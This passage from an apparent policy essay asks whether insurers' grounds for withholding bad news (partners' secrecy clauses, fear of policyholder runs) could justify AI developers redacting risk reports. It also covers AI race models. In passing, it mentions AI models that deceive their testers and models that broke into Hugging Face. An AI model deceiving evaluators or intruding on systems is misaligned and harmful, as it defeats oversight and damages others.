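She notes that a developer could instead use the clause's other ground and claim that it must redact a partner's secret to comply with federal or state law, though she considers it uncertain which justifications would be enough. The argument is probably strongest where the partner's information is itself a trade secret, since publishing it without consent might break trade secret law. It is weaker for information that is merely confidential, such as a customer's name. The developer would then have to argue that breaking a contract amounts to breaking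 state law, but a breach of contract is normally a private dispute that ends in damages.

Standard secrecy clauses complicate this further because they usually exempt disclosures that the law compels. SB 53 compels disclosure unless, among other things, another law requires secrecy. So whether the developer must publish may depend on whether the contract binds it, which depends on whether it must publish. An insurer whose reinsurance contract contains the usual exemption faces the same circular problem under Solvency II. The final text of Guideline 32 favors publication, because an insurer that followed it would never have promised secrecy.

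Martinez also warns that the usual exception may not cover disclosures that the law leaves optional. This matters for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which no law requires. A supplier's secrecy clause might allow Anthropic to disclose a fact in a transparency report that California requires, but prohibit it from disclosing the same fact in a fuller report that it publishes voluntarily.

Her other concern is the summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The redaction clause applies only to published documents, so developers presumably can't remove a partner's secrets from those summaries. This seems less serious, because a standard confidentiality clause should allow disclosures the law requires, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

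### Old promises and new ones

A secrecy promise made before anyone required a public report deserves more respect than one made afterwards, because the partner relied on it and the firm can't have been trying to escape a duty that didn't exist. OpenAI, for example, made its deal with the Associated Press more than two years before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. By contrast, a developer that signs a broad secrecy clause today knows what California requires.

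For insurers, existing secrecy promises should fairly quickly stop being a reason to withhold information, because reinsurance contracts commonly last a year and the insurer can change the terms at each renewal. Data licences may last much longer, and a secrecy clause can stay in force after the contract ends. A disclosure rule for frontier AI could let developers keep an older promise until the contract comes up for renewal, and set a final date for promises that have no end date.

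One way to learn who benefits from a secrecy promise, which its age doesn't reveal, is to require the firm to ask its partner for a release. If the partner agrees, the firm can no longer withhold the information on this ground. If the partner refuses, the firm can say so in its report, which is more informative than citing "contractual obligations". A firm that wants to keep the information secret might hint that it would welcome a refusal, and a reinsurer hoping for next year's business could go along. Even then, the firm would have to ask and put the answer on record.

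A partner may also have a weak reason for wanting secrecy. The storm reinsurer wants to stop its other customers from comparing terms, much like the lenders in Saavedra's study. Solvency II protects the reinsurer anyway, but an AI rule could be stricter and make secrecy depend on what the partner would lose if the developer published the information without naming the partner. The hospital would probably lose very little.

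### Whether AI rules limit what developers can promise

This ground applies to AI more easily than most, since developers plainly do make promises of secrecy. But AI has no equivalent of the insurance supervisor, who can read the secrecy clause before agreeing to the omission. Some promises may even stop outside reviewers from seeing the information. The version of a risk report that Anthropic gives its reviewers can leave out information where "legal prohibitions" require it, and it isn't clear whether a contract with a supplier counts as a prohibition. Insurers have had a similar problem on a small scale. The 2015 guidelines mention outsourcing agreements that led insurers to leave credit ratings out of the data they sent to supervisors, and EIOPA wanted those insurers to explain how they still took all the relevant information into account.

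California's redaction clause doesn't list promises of secrecy to business partners, so a developer gains much less by making one, and California has less need for a rule like Guideline 32. Under the EU code, a developer hardly needs such a promise to withhold information, because it can already remove "sensitive commercial information". The problem of a developer creating its own exemptions by promising secrecy is therefore greatest under Anthropic's policy, which accepts contractual obligations as a reason to redact.

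The same policy contains two provisions that resemble Guideline 32. A designated officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Since Anthropic aims to minimise redactions, the officer could object to a needlessly broad secrecy clause. But the policy also allows redactions for contractual reasons, so the officer could also approve it. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. Like Guideline 32, this commitment limits in advance what the company's contracts will contain, but it protects what employees can say and doesn't affect what Anthropic itself publishes.

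Martinez recommends private contract terms that would achieve much of what the guideline would. She advises developers and their partners to write specific exceptions for safety disclosures that the law requires or permits, instead of relying on standard wording. Including disclosures that the law only permits could cover voluntary reports as well. She also suggests that developers might give partners notice before disclosing anything. The notice period would have to be short, since a developer in California must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model. Her purpose is to protect the companies from liability, but these terms would also benefit people who read the reports.

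Regulators would have to adapt Guideline 32 for AI. The SFCR has fixed headings, so an insurer knows when it signs a contract what it will have to publish. An AI developer negotiating a data licence can't know what the report on its next model will need to explain. The rule for AI would have to list the kinds of fact that no contract may keep secret, such as what a model can do, how its safeguards performed and what happened in an incident, while leaving partners' names and prices confidential. It should also apply regardless of why the developer signed, because a rule that depends on motive would be as hard to enforce against developers as against insurers.

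## Policyholder runs

An insurer with bad news could argue that publishing it might start a run and destroy the company. Solvency II Article 53 doesn't recognise this ground for withholding information, so the insurer would in effect be arguing that the law requires too much disclosure. The argument deserves careful testing because, if it is right, secrecy protects policyholders as well as the insurer.

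The argument has four premises:

1. Policyholders can surrender their policies, which means ending them early in return for cash.
2. To pay them, the insurer has to sell investments quickly, for less than they would be worth if it kept them.
3. The loss on those sales falls on the policyholders who stay.
4. Bad news makes each policyholder expect others to leave.

Even a policyholder who thinks the insurer is sound may then surrender their policy, because keeping it is risky if others surrender theirs. If enough people reason this way, publication causes the failure of an insurer that would otherwise have paid everyone in full. The argument applies only to insurers that were solvent before publication. If an insurer already couldn't pay everyone, publication reveals the failure and mostly affects who bears the loss.

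### A worked example

Suppose a life insurer would owe its policyholders €100 million if they all surrendered. It has €20 million in cash and bonds worth €84 million if it holds them, so it is solvent by €4 million. But if it sells bonds in a hurry, buyers pay only 85% of what the bonds are worth if held.

The insurer pays the first €20 million of surrenders from cash, at no extra cost. After that, it must sell bonds worth about €1.18 (€1 ÷ 0.85) to raise each €1, losing about 17.6 cents. It has €4 million to lose, so it can raise about €22.7 million this way. Together with the cash, that covers about €42.7 million in surrenders. If more than about 43% of policyholders leave, the insurer can't pay the rest in full.

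| Share who surrender | Value of the bonds left | Owed to those who stay | Available per €1 owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €84.0m | €80.0m | €1.05 |
| 42.7% | €57.3m | €57.3m | €1.00 |
| 60% | €36.9m | €40.0m | €0.92 |
| 80% | €13.4m | €20.0m | €0.67 |

A policyholder can safely stay if she expects 30% of policyholders to surrender their policies. If she expects 60% to surrender, she will too, because she would get a full euro by surrendering and 92 cents by staying. Either expectation can prove correct with the same bonds and managers. On this argument, a published report does harm if it moves enough policyholders from expecting 30% to surrender to expecting 60%.

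Now suppose the insurer keeps 5% of the value of each surrendered policy as a charge. If policies worth *s* million are surrendered, it pays out 0.95*s*, and the limit comes where the remaining bonds just cover the remaining policies:

84 − (0.95*s* − 20) ÷ 0.85 = 100 − *s*, which gives *s* ≈ 64.

The insurer can therefore pay the remaining policyholders in full unless more than about 64% leave. The surrender charge also gives policyholders less reason to leave. Those who leave are certain to get 95 cents on the dollar, and those who stay get less than that only if more than about 75% of policies are surrendered. With a charge of 8.6%, those who stay would lose nothing even if everyone else left.

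The €84 million is the least certain number in the example. Nobody can observe what bonds are "worth if held", because that depends on which borrowers will pay. An insurer in trouble will tend to say that its bonds are sound and that panic has pushed their market price too low, but sometimes the market price will be accurate.

### Which policies can start a run

The first premise doesn't hold for most insurance other than life insurance. A car policy contains no savings, so a driver who cancels gets back at most the unused part of the premium, and the insurer no longer has to cover that driver's accidents. An alarming report doesn't increase claims either, because claims depend on crashes. After bad news, the property insurer with the storm contract could lose customers at renewal, but those customers couldn't demand a share of its bonds.

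The argument also doesn't fit many life insurance products. Pensioners already receiving an annuity usually can't exchange it for cash. The value of a unit-linked policy follows a fund, and policyholders who leave are normally paid at the fund's current price, so they bear most of any market fall. The argument fits best where an insurer has guaranteed a cash value and put the money into investments that are hard to sell.

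Even there, leaving can be expensive. ACLI (2026), the American life insurers' trade body, says that surrender charges, tax consequences and regulatory "circuit breakers" deter mass withdrawals. ACLI has an interest in saying so, but the worked example supports its claim about surrender charges. The better these deterrents work, the less reason an insurer has to keep bad news secret.

### First Executive

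First Executive was an American insurer that had invested heavily in junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrowers are more likely to default. Regulators seized its main subsidiaries in April 1991. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Gilson (1994), in *The Collapse of First Executive Corporation*, found that adverse publicity during the junk bond slump of 1989 and 1990 had fuelled a run. The company had to liquidate $4 billion of its portfolio, and the market then rose by 50–60% in 1991 and 1992. More traditional insurers had not received comparable press coverage.

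The First Executive case supports the run argument better than the others here. If the company got $4 billion for the bonds, and they would have risen with the market, selling early cost it at least $2 billion. Whether it was insolvent when regulators stepped in depends on whether one values its bonds at that week's prices or at those of a year or two later.

But policyholders in 1990 couldn't know that junk bonds would recover. If the bonds had fallen further, the people who left early would have been right to go, and anyone denied the information would have lost more. Omitting the information from First Executive's own report probably wouldn't have helped much anyway, because newspapers could still have reported that junk bonds had slumped and that the company held a lot of them.

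### General American

General American, a life insurer in St. Louis, had sold $6.8 billion of funding agreements, which are short-term investments for institutions. Many let holders demand repayment with seven days' notice. The company had put the money into medium-term securities, according to the newsletter Insurance Observer, which called this one of the most foolhardy financial speculations.

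On 26 July 1999 General American ended an arrangement with another insurer and took $3.4 billion of liabilities back onto its books. CNNMoney (1999) reported that this led Moody's and other rating agencies to downgrade the company, and that investors rushed to redeem. By 10 August Missouri's insurance department was supervising the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Met Life in Talks to Buy General American* identifies the redeeming investors as money market funds, which are professional investors, while the company's 300,000 customers held life and health policies and annuities.

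Disclosure plainly helped cause this run, and the company was probably solvent when the run began. Insurance Observer estimated the losses at $400–600 million, against a surplus of $1.3 billion at the end of 1998. MetLife bought the parent company for about $1.2 billion. When it announced that the purchase was complete, MetLife (2000) said policies were unaffected and that the proceeds, after permitted charges, would ultimately go to General American's policyholders.

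Yet investors learned something important from the downgrade, which was that the company owed billions at a week's notice and couldn't raise the money in a week. General American had also tried secrecy. Its agreement with the other insurer's parent barred that company from mentioning the deal to rating agencies without General American's approval. Insurance Observer suspected that this was an attempt to avoid a downgrade. It also defended Moody's against critics who thought the agency should have waited. If Moody's had waited, the seven-day clauses would have remained in place, and the next piece of bad news could still have led policyholders to use them.

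Some contracts tied withdrawals directly to bad news through "downgrade puts", clauses that let a holder demand its money if the insurer's rating falls. At a Society of Actuaries (2000) session, the actuary Laura Rosenthal recalled that regulators had started to discuss these clauses early in 1999, months before General American's trouble. An insurer that signs them creates much of the danger of a run that it would later cite as a reason for withholding information.

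### Eurovita

Eurovita was a mid-sized Italian life insurer owned by Cinven, a British private equity firm. An IMF review of Italian insurance supervision describes Eurovita's failure in detail. The supervisor, IVASS, found faults in how Eurovita calculated its capital in 2018 and required a plan to restore its capital if its solvency ratio fell below 150%. The ratio fell below 150%, and Cinven didn't supply the capital IVASS asked for. In a 2021 stress test, a calculation of how an insurer would fare in a market crisis, Eurovita's ratio dropped to 9%. Inspectors then corrected its actual ratio for the end of 2021 from 136% to 116%.

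By the end of September 2022 Eurovita no longer met its capital requirement. It had calculated that it needed €642 million to reach the 200% solvency ratio that IVASS now demanded. No outside investor was interested. On 31 January 2023 IVASS appointed an administrator, who soon reported a surge of surrenders that threatened to force Eurovita to sell assets at a loss. On 6 February IVASS suspended surrenders, and it kept them suspended until the end of October.

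Eurovita was already weak before publication. It had lost its capital cushion, which insurers must hold on top of what they owe, and its owner wouldn't replace it. An insurer can fall short of this requirement and still be solvent, but the run threatened to turn the shortage of capital into losses for policyholders. The freeze prevented those losses. Other insurers and banks took over the policies, and no policyholder lost money.

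Eurovita also had to publish its solvency ratio in its SFCR every year, so readers could presumably see some of the decline. The IMF mentions rising surrenders only in the last months before the administrator arrived, and a surge only afterwards. The supervisor's intervention, rather than the published ratio, seems to have frightened people, and no insurer could have kept that intervention out of the news by leaving information out of its annual report.

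Fear may have spread to other companies. ITIJ's *Italian life insurers credit negative in January 2023* reports that withdrawals across Italian life insurance were 48% higher that January than a year earlier, and that Moody's thought Eurovita's troubles had influenced the figures. But the administrator arrived only on the last day of January, so news of the appointment can't explain much of that month's increase. Interest rates had also risen, giving savers a reason to surrender old policies and buy something that pays more.

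### How much of a run is fear of other people

It is hard to tell from one collapse whether policyholders feared bad assets or feared that others would withdraw first, because the two fears usually grow together. *Self-Fulfilling Runs* (Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani, 2020) separated them for American life insurers in 2007 and 2008, when institutional investors withdrew $18 billion from securities that they could hand back to the insurers for cash. The paper compared debts whose structures differed for reasons unrelated to the crisis. Where the structure gave investors more reason to worry about others leaving first, extra withdrawals were evidence of that worry.

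They attributed at least 40% of the run, or about $7.2 billion, to amplification by such self-fulfilling fears. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because an insurer's assets alone don't determine how many people leave.

The estimate doesn't show that secrecy would have saved the $7.2 billion, though. It measures how investors reacted to each other, not whether insurers' own reports triggered those reactions. The investors were also institutions whose contracts made leaving easy. Someone with a twenty-year savings policy and a surrender charge may behave quite differently.

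I would also expect such investors to notice trouble without a report.

 Money market funds follow ratings and market prices every day, while an SFCR comes out once a year.

Share prices also can't show whether publishing risk reports causes runs. Gatzert and Heidinger studied how the stock market reacted when European insurers published their first SFCRs in 2017, but an insurer's shares can fall on a bad report without any customer surrendering a policy, and many insurers have no listed shares. A proper test of the run argument would compare each insurer's surrenders before and after publication.

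### What American insurers may say about their capital

American states restrict what insurers can say about their own financial strength. State regulators compare each insurer's capital with several thresholds set by a formula called risk-based capital, or RBC. An insurer that falls below the highest threshold must give its regulator a recovery plan, and if it falls below the lowest, the regulator must take control.

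Rhode Island's *Risk-Based Capital (RBC) for Insurers Act* contains a typical ban on publicizing insurers' RBC levels. Nobody in the insurance business may publish a statement about them in a newspaper, on the radio or "in any other way", with a narrow exception for rebutting false claims. The legislature's stated reasons were that competitors could use the filed reports to damage an insurer, and that RBC is a tool for regulators which would mislead people who used it to rank companies. Preventing runs was not among these reasons, although the ban looks like a rule against starting them.

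The secrecy is also far from complete. Debevoise's *Risky Business* (2024) explains that insurers' public annual statements have long included both the capital and the threshold needed to work out the ratio. Many companies have published the ratio themselves. In 2024 a task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings state regulators together, proposed to spell out that the ban covered press releases and earnings presentations. Most commenters objected. The life insurers' trade body said that sharing ratios had strengthened public confidence in American regulation during and after the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

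This testimony is notable because the industry would suffer in a run, though insurers with good ratios have the most to gain from publishing them. The task force postponed its decision. The NAIC's *Exposure of Proposed Revisions to the RBC Preamble* (2026), a new draft, accepted that insurers may disclose some RBC information where state law allows, and said they should add a statement about its limits. Regulators approved a revised text in the summer of 2026. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators Save Annuity Buyer Access to Issuer Risk-Based Capital Scores* (2026), it lets insurers disclose their ratios, though some states still limit what they can say.

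American law comes closest to protecting insurers from runs by keeping their recovery plans confidential. An insurer that has fallen below a capital threshold can work on a solution without publishing it, but readers can still find out that it is in trouble by dividing its reported capital by its required capital.

### What the UK regulator published

Britain has moved towards more disclosure. On 24 November 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, published stress test results for 11 named life insurers. In the Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test* (2025), the PRA says it wanted to strengthen "market understanding and discipline". The scenario combined lower interest rates, falling share and property prices, and a wave of defaults. In the scenario, the insurers' combined solvency ratio fell from 185% to 154%, and each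 insurer still met its capital requirement.

The individual results added information that the ordinary solvency ratios didn't provide. Partnership Life looked much stronger than Scottish Widows before the stress, with a ratio of 183% against 144%. After the stress, Partnership was at 112% and Scottish Widows at 146%, according to the Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test 2025 insurer-specific results* (2025). Someone who accepted the run argument would have wanted to withhold this kind of result.

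The exercise is still a weak test of that argument. No insurer failed, and the PRA had stressed that there was no pass mark. The 11 companies were also leading sellers of bulk annuities, which take over company schemes' pension promises, and pensioners can't withdraw their money from an annuity in a panic. The most interested readers were pension trustees choosing an insurer. Pinsent Masons' *Caveats to life insurance stress test results, pension trustees told* reports that experts advised trustees to avoid "overly simplistic comparisons".

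The PRA doesn't seem to base what it publishes on the danger of runs. The Bank of England plans to publish only aggregate findings from its 2026 test of general insurers, even though their customers have hardly anything to surrender.

### When disclosing a stress test does harm

Economists have worked out the theory of stress test disclosure mainly for banks, where runs are a greater danger than at insurers. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, identify several drawbacks. Banks may behave worse to look good on the test. Traders may stop gathering their own information, so supervisors learn less from market prices. And people may react too strongly to public news.

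Publishing bad news can contribute to a run because it shows policyholders that others have the same information. In the worked example, a policyholder who privately hears that the bonds have lost a little value has no reason to think that others know. If she reads it in a published report, she knows that others can read it too, and that they know she can. The news may justify only a small loss of confidence, but publication gives everyone a second reason to leave, which is that others might. Harm is most likely when the insurer is close to the point where a run would break it, policyholders can leave cheaply, and the news is easy to misread.

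Goldstein and Sapra nevertheless conclude that disclosure is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they recommend that the Federal Reserve publish each bank's exposures in detail but keep its test models secret so that banks can't prepare for the test. The public would still see bad news about a bank.

Keeping results secret also makes it harder for a supervisor to act on them, because the public can see its actions. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a theoretical paper from the Philadelphia Fed, models examiners who can hide their findings but not their interventions. In the model, banks speak frankly only if the regulator sometimes doesn't intervene, and lenders, knowing this, charge banks more. When IVASS appointed an administrator at Eurovita, for example, the public could see that the insurer was in trouble,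 whatever IVASS had kept private until then.

Withholding a result that people expect to see can cause alarm too. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a Covid-19 stress test, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that anything short of full transparency risked instability. Likewise, if one insurer got permission to leave out its solvency ratio for fear of a run, the notice that the ratio was withheld could itself start the run.

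### Stopping a run without secrecy

The run argument depends on all its premises, so a regulator can stop a run by making any one of them false. Surrender charges target the third premise by making policyholders who leave pay for some of the damage they cause. They also penalise people who leave for ordinary reasons, such as losing a job. An insurer could reduce this unfairness by charging more only when its bonds have fallen in value.

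A freeze temporarily stops policyholders from cashing in their policies. Eurovita (2023) said its suspension didn't apply to supplementary pensions, maturing policies or claims, so the people with the most pressing needs could still get their money. Everyone else waited almost nine months. Freezes can also backfire, because policyholders who expect one have a reason to cash in before it starts.

Lending can prevent forced sales. When a new company, Cronos Vita, took over Eurovita's policies, banks gave it credit lines to cover surrenders, with securities as collateral, so it could pay departing policyholders without selling bonds at low prices. In the worked example, if a lender accepted the bonds as collateral at close to their full value, the insurer would avoid the 15% loss and policyholders would no longer have a reason to run.

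Guarantee schemes can reassure policyholders who keep their policies. A 2023 law created one for life insurance in Italy, covering up to €100,000 per claimant if an insurer goes into compulsory liquidation. According to the IMF, the fund raised €365.3 million in its first year, about 12% of its €3.09 billion target for 2035. Such a scheme would reassure an ordinary saver at a company like Eurovita, but it would have done nothing for the money market funds at General American, whose claims were far larger. For those funds, the remedy lies in the contract terms, and a regulator could limit how much an insurer may borrow under contracts repayable at seven days' notice.

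### Who pays for secrecy

Secrecy leaves some people better informed than others. Suppose the bonds in the worked example are really worth only €76 million. The insurer then has €96 million to meet €100 million of policies. If it stopped payments at once and divided what it had among policyholders, each would get 96 cents per euro owed.

Suppose instead that the insurer says nothing, but the best-informed 30% work it out and surrender at full value. The insurer pays them its €20 million of cash and raises the other €10 million by selling bonds worth about €11.8 million. That leaves €64.2 million for the 70% who knew nothing, or about 92 cents per euro owed. They lose an extra 4 cents per euro because others knew more. Anyone who bought a policy during the silence would share the loss without having had a chance to avoid it.

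An insurer could object that this example assumes insolvency, while the run argument is about solvent companies. But policyholders can't tell whether their insurer is solvent, and its managers have every incentive to believe it is. If an insurer could justify withholding information by its own view of its bonds, that justification would be easiest to claim in the cases where withholding did most harm. A supervisor could check the claim, but it would rely on the same uncertain values, and it might be slow to admit that an insurer it had supervised for years was failing.

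Publishing bad news about an insurer without restricting surrenders is unfair, because the policyholders who read it first can withdraw their money before the others. Supervisors can avoid this by keeping an intervention secret until they are ready to freeze surrenders, then announcing both together. IVASS suspended surrenders six days after appointing Eurovita's administrator, which gave alert policyholders time to withdraw first. Keeping a planned freeze secret for a few days would have protected the others without requiring any insurer to leave bad news out of its annual report.

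## Whether AI developers face anything like a run

An AI developer has no policyholders, so the run argument applies only if members of some other group could quickly withdraw money, at the expense of those who stay, because each expects the others to leave. The possible groups are the developer's users, its investors and lenders, its rivals, and the general public.

### Users

Users can leave more easily than most policyholders. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that its contracts often let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice.

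But a departing user takes no money out. A life insurer owes its policyholder a cash value, while a developer mostly owes its customer a service, and that duty ends when the customer leaves. The developer loses future income, as a car insurer does when drivers don't renew, but it doesn't have to sell assets to pay the people who leave.

In the short term, the users who stay may benefit, because fewer people share the same chips. In the long term, Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not anyone uses it. It would struggle to cover that cost by charging the remaining customers more, because they could switch to a rival, so shareholders would bear most of the loss.

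The AI customer closest to a policyholder is a business that has built its software around one model. If the developer failed, the business would have to rebuild quickly, so it might switch early if it heard that others were leaving. But it would pay for the rebuilding either way, and switching first would only give it more time to do the work. Anthropic has also been offering customers discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which discourage leaving much as surrender charges do in insurance.

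OpenAI lost users suddenly in early 2026. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% the day after it announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified projects, according to Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI*. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that an earlier boycott, QuitGPT, was inspired by a marketing professor who argued that reducing OpenAI's subscriber numbers could shake the stock market. These users wanted others to leave with them, but they left in protest, and their leaving did not cause those who stayed to lose money. They also objected to a military contract and political donations, which redacting a risk report would not have hidden.

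### Investors and lenders

A shareholder who wants to leave sells their shares to somebody else, and the company pays nothing. A low share price makes new money more expensive to raise, but it doesn't reduce the money the company already has.

Lenders could start a run on an AI developer if they had lent on terms like General American's seven-day agreements, but Anthropic's borrowing looks different. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), the company had $6.2 billion of current debt at the end of June, owed to Amazon as notes that can convert into shares, and in September it arranged a five-year, $15 billion bank facility. OpenAI seems to owe banks little, since a $520 million credit line was enough to make Bank of America one of its largest lenders in July, according to CNA's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead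 of IPO*.

Anthropic's larger problem is paying for what it has promised to buy. On 30 September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and about $895.4 billion of commitments, of which $69.8 billion fell due within 12 months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Those funds would cover that amount nearly twice over. Paying for the rest depends on growth, and Anthropic warned investors that slow growth could strain its liquidity and make defaults more likely (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

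A bad enough risk report could therefore drive away customers, and losing them could cost Anthropic funding. This spiral would probably take months, and it could happen even if no lender feared what other lenders might do.

The nearest thing to callable funding is a loan to SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, which has borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI stake. SoftBank must post cash or repay early in some circumstances, such as a sharp fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*. To raise the cash, SoftBank might have to sell assets cheaply, as an insurer does in a run. If it sold OpenAI shares, their price could fall further. But OpenAI doesn't owe this money and keeps whatever SoftBank has already invested, though it could lose the next investment.

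Banks were still willing to lend to SoftBank after OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, around 20 banks joined an enlarged $11.9 billion loan to SoftBank, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). The yield on one of SoftBank's bonds rose from 6.7% to 8.2% during the year, but Business Today's *SoftBank plans $11 billion junk bond sale* (2026) attributes this partly to rising yields on American government debt.

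### What developers must tell investors

Even if investors could run, a developer selling shares in America couldn't use that as a reason to withhold information from them, because securities law requires it to disclose the risks that would matter to a buyer. That requirement plainly covers a fact that would make investors flee, so the developer's duty to publish grows with its fear of a run.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how extensive disclosures under this duty can be. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

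The first public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, submitted on 26 October, left out the total of the company's spending commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) calls the figure redacted, though it may not have been ready. Anthropic published the total, $895.4 billion, in an amended version a week later. Investors then paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected, so the size of the liability did not deter them.

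A prospectus is a poor substitute for a risk report, however, because it is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing offers little to anyone else. If a model could help someone build a weapon, an investor mainly needs to know what that might cost the company.

### Whether a loss of funding would hurt the public

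An insurer's customers can lose their savings when it fails, whereas an AI developer's failure costs its shareholders their money and leaves its customers looking for another supplier. Financial trouble at a developer could also harm the public indirectly, since a developer short of cash might cut its safety work, or creditors might sell its models to a buyer with weaker security. These dangers are plausible, but regulators could reduce them by requiring developers to store their models securely and keep enough money to wind down. Withholding bad news from the public would not fix the developer's finances.

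Losing money might also slow a developer down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that slowing down for even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that believes this can't easily argue that the public needs protection from anything that slows its work. It could reply that Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, and that if a careful developer alone runs out of money, careless ones will take its place. Whether this reply works depends on how rivals respond to one another.

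### Rival developers

A developer's rivals have no money to withdraw from it, but developers may still create a danger together if each hurries because it expects the others to. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this and found that more information about capabilities can make a disaster more likely.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

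A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team holds back as long as:

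*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which gives *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.2 and stay ahead, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If neither team knew how close the race was, neither would cut its precautions because it was close.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
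|---|---|---|---|
| ***μ* = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| ***μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A developer could cite the first two rows as a reason to keep a new model's abilities secret. But the 0% applies only if developers don't know their own capabilities. In 2013 the paper could argue that researchers were effectively in that position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now test their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns, where secrecy helps less. In the third row, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, secrecy makes things worse.

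The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the race happens once, one team wins everything, and every precaution slows the team that takes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out the further assumption that a disaster hurts all the teams equally.

The model's most important assumption for risk reports is that teams already know exactly how danger depends on safety and can learn only how capable they and their rivals are. It doesn't include news that a safeguard has failed or that an AI model deceived its testers. It therefore offers some support for withholding information about how far ahead a developer is, but none for withholding news of such failures.

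Such a race resembles a run because a leader that would prefer to be careful cuts its precautions for fear of the second team, much as a policyholder who trusts her insurer may leave because she fears that others will. But a run starts when a firm publishes bad news about itself, whereas the dangerous news in a race is that a developer is doing well. A run also mainly hurts the people who stay, while a disaster could hurt people who were never in the race. Finally, the same insurer may survive or fail depending on what its policyholders expect, but the race model gives only one level of risk for each set of conditions.

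Openness about risk can also help rival developers slow down together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. (According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the share sale that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, without mentioning this condition.) A developer that will slow down only if others do needs evidence that they are, and their risk reports could provide some.

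Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that teams could agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow, and admit that secrecy can undermine the trust such an agreement needs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which mostly concerns governments, notes that the case for racing assumes somebody else is racing or soon will be. Disclosure lets a rival check that assumption.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, in which coming second can be so bad for developers that they race however large the shared catastrophe might be. If this model is right, publishing evidence of danger won't restrain developers, but it won't make them race faster either, so the model gives them no reason to withhold the evidence.

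A modest case remains for withholding the exact abilities of an unreleased model. Anthropic has been more open. The Next Web reported that in August the company disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to sell and that was somewhat more capable than its best released model. A developer more worried about a race could disclose only whether such a model had crossed a danger threshold.

### Alarm among the public

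People who neither use nor fund AI have nothing to withdraw, so they can't start a run. They can become alarmed and protest or press politicians to act. Unlike a run, their alarm doesn't usually cause the harm they fear, because it doesn't make a model more dangerous.

Hoarding would be an exception. Suppose a developer announced that its model had helped someone make a dangerous virus. People might empty the pharmacies because they expected others to do the same, causing a real shortage. The risk of hoarding is a good reason to warn the health authorities first and let them choose when to tell the public, but a poor reason to leave the event out of a report published months later.

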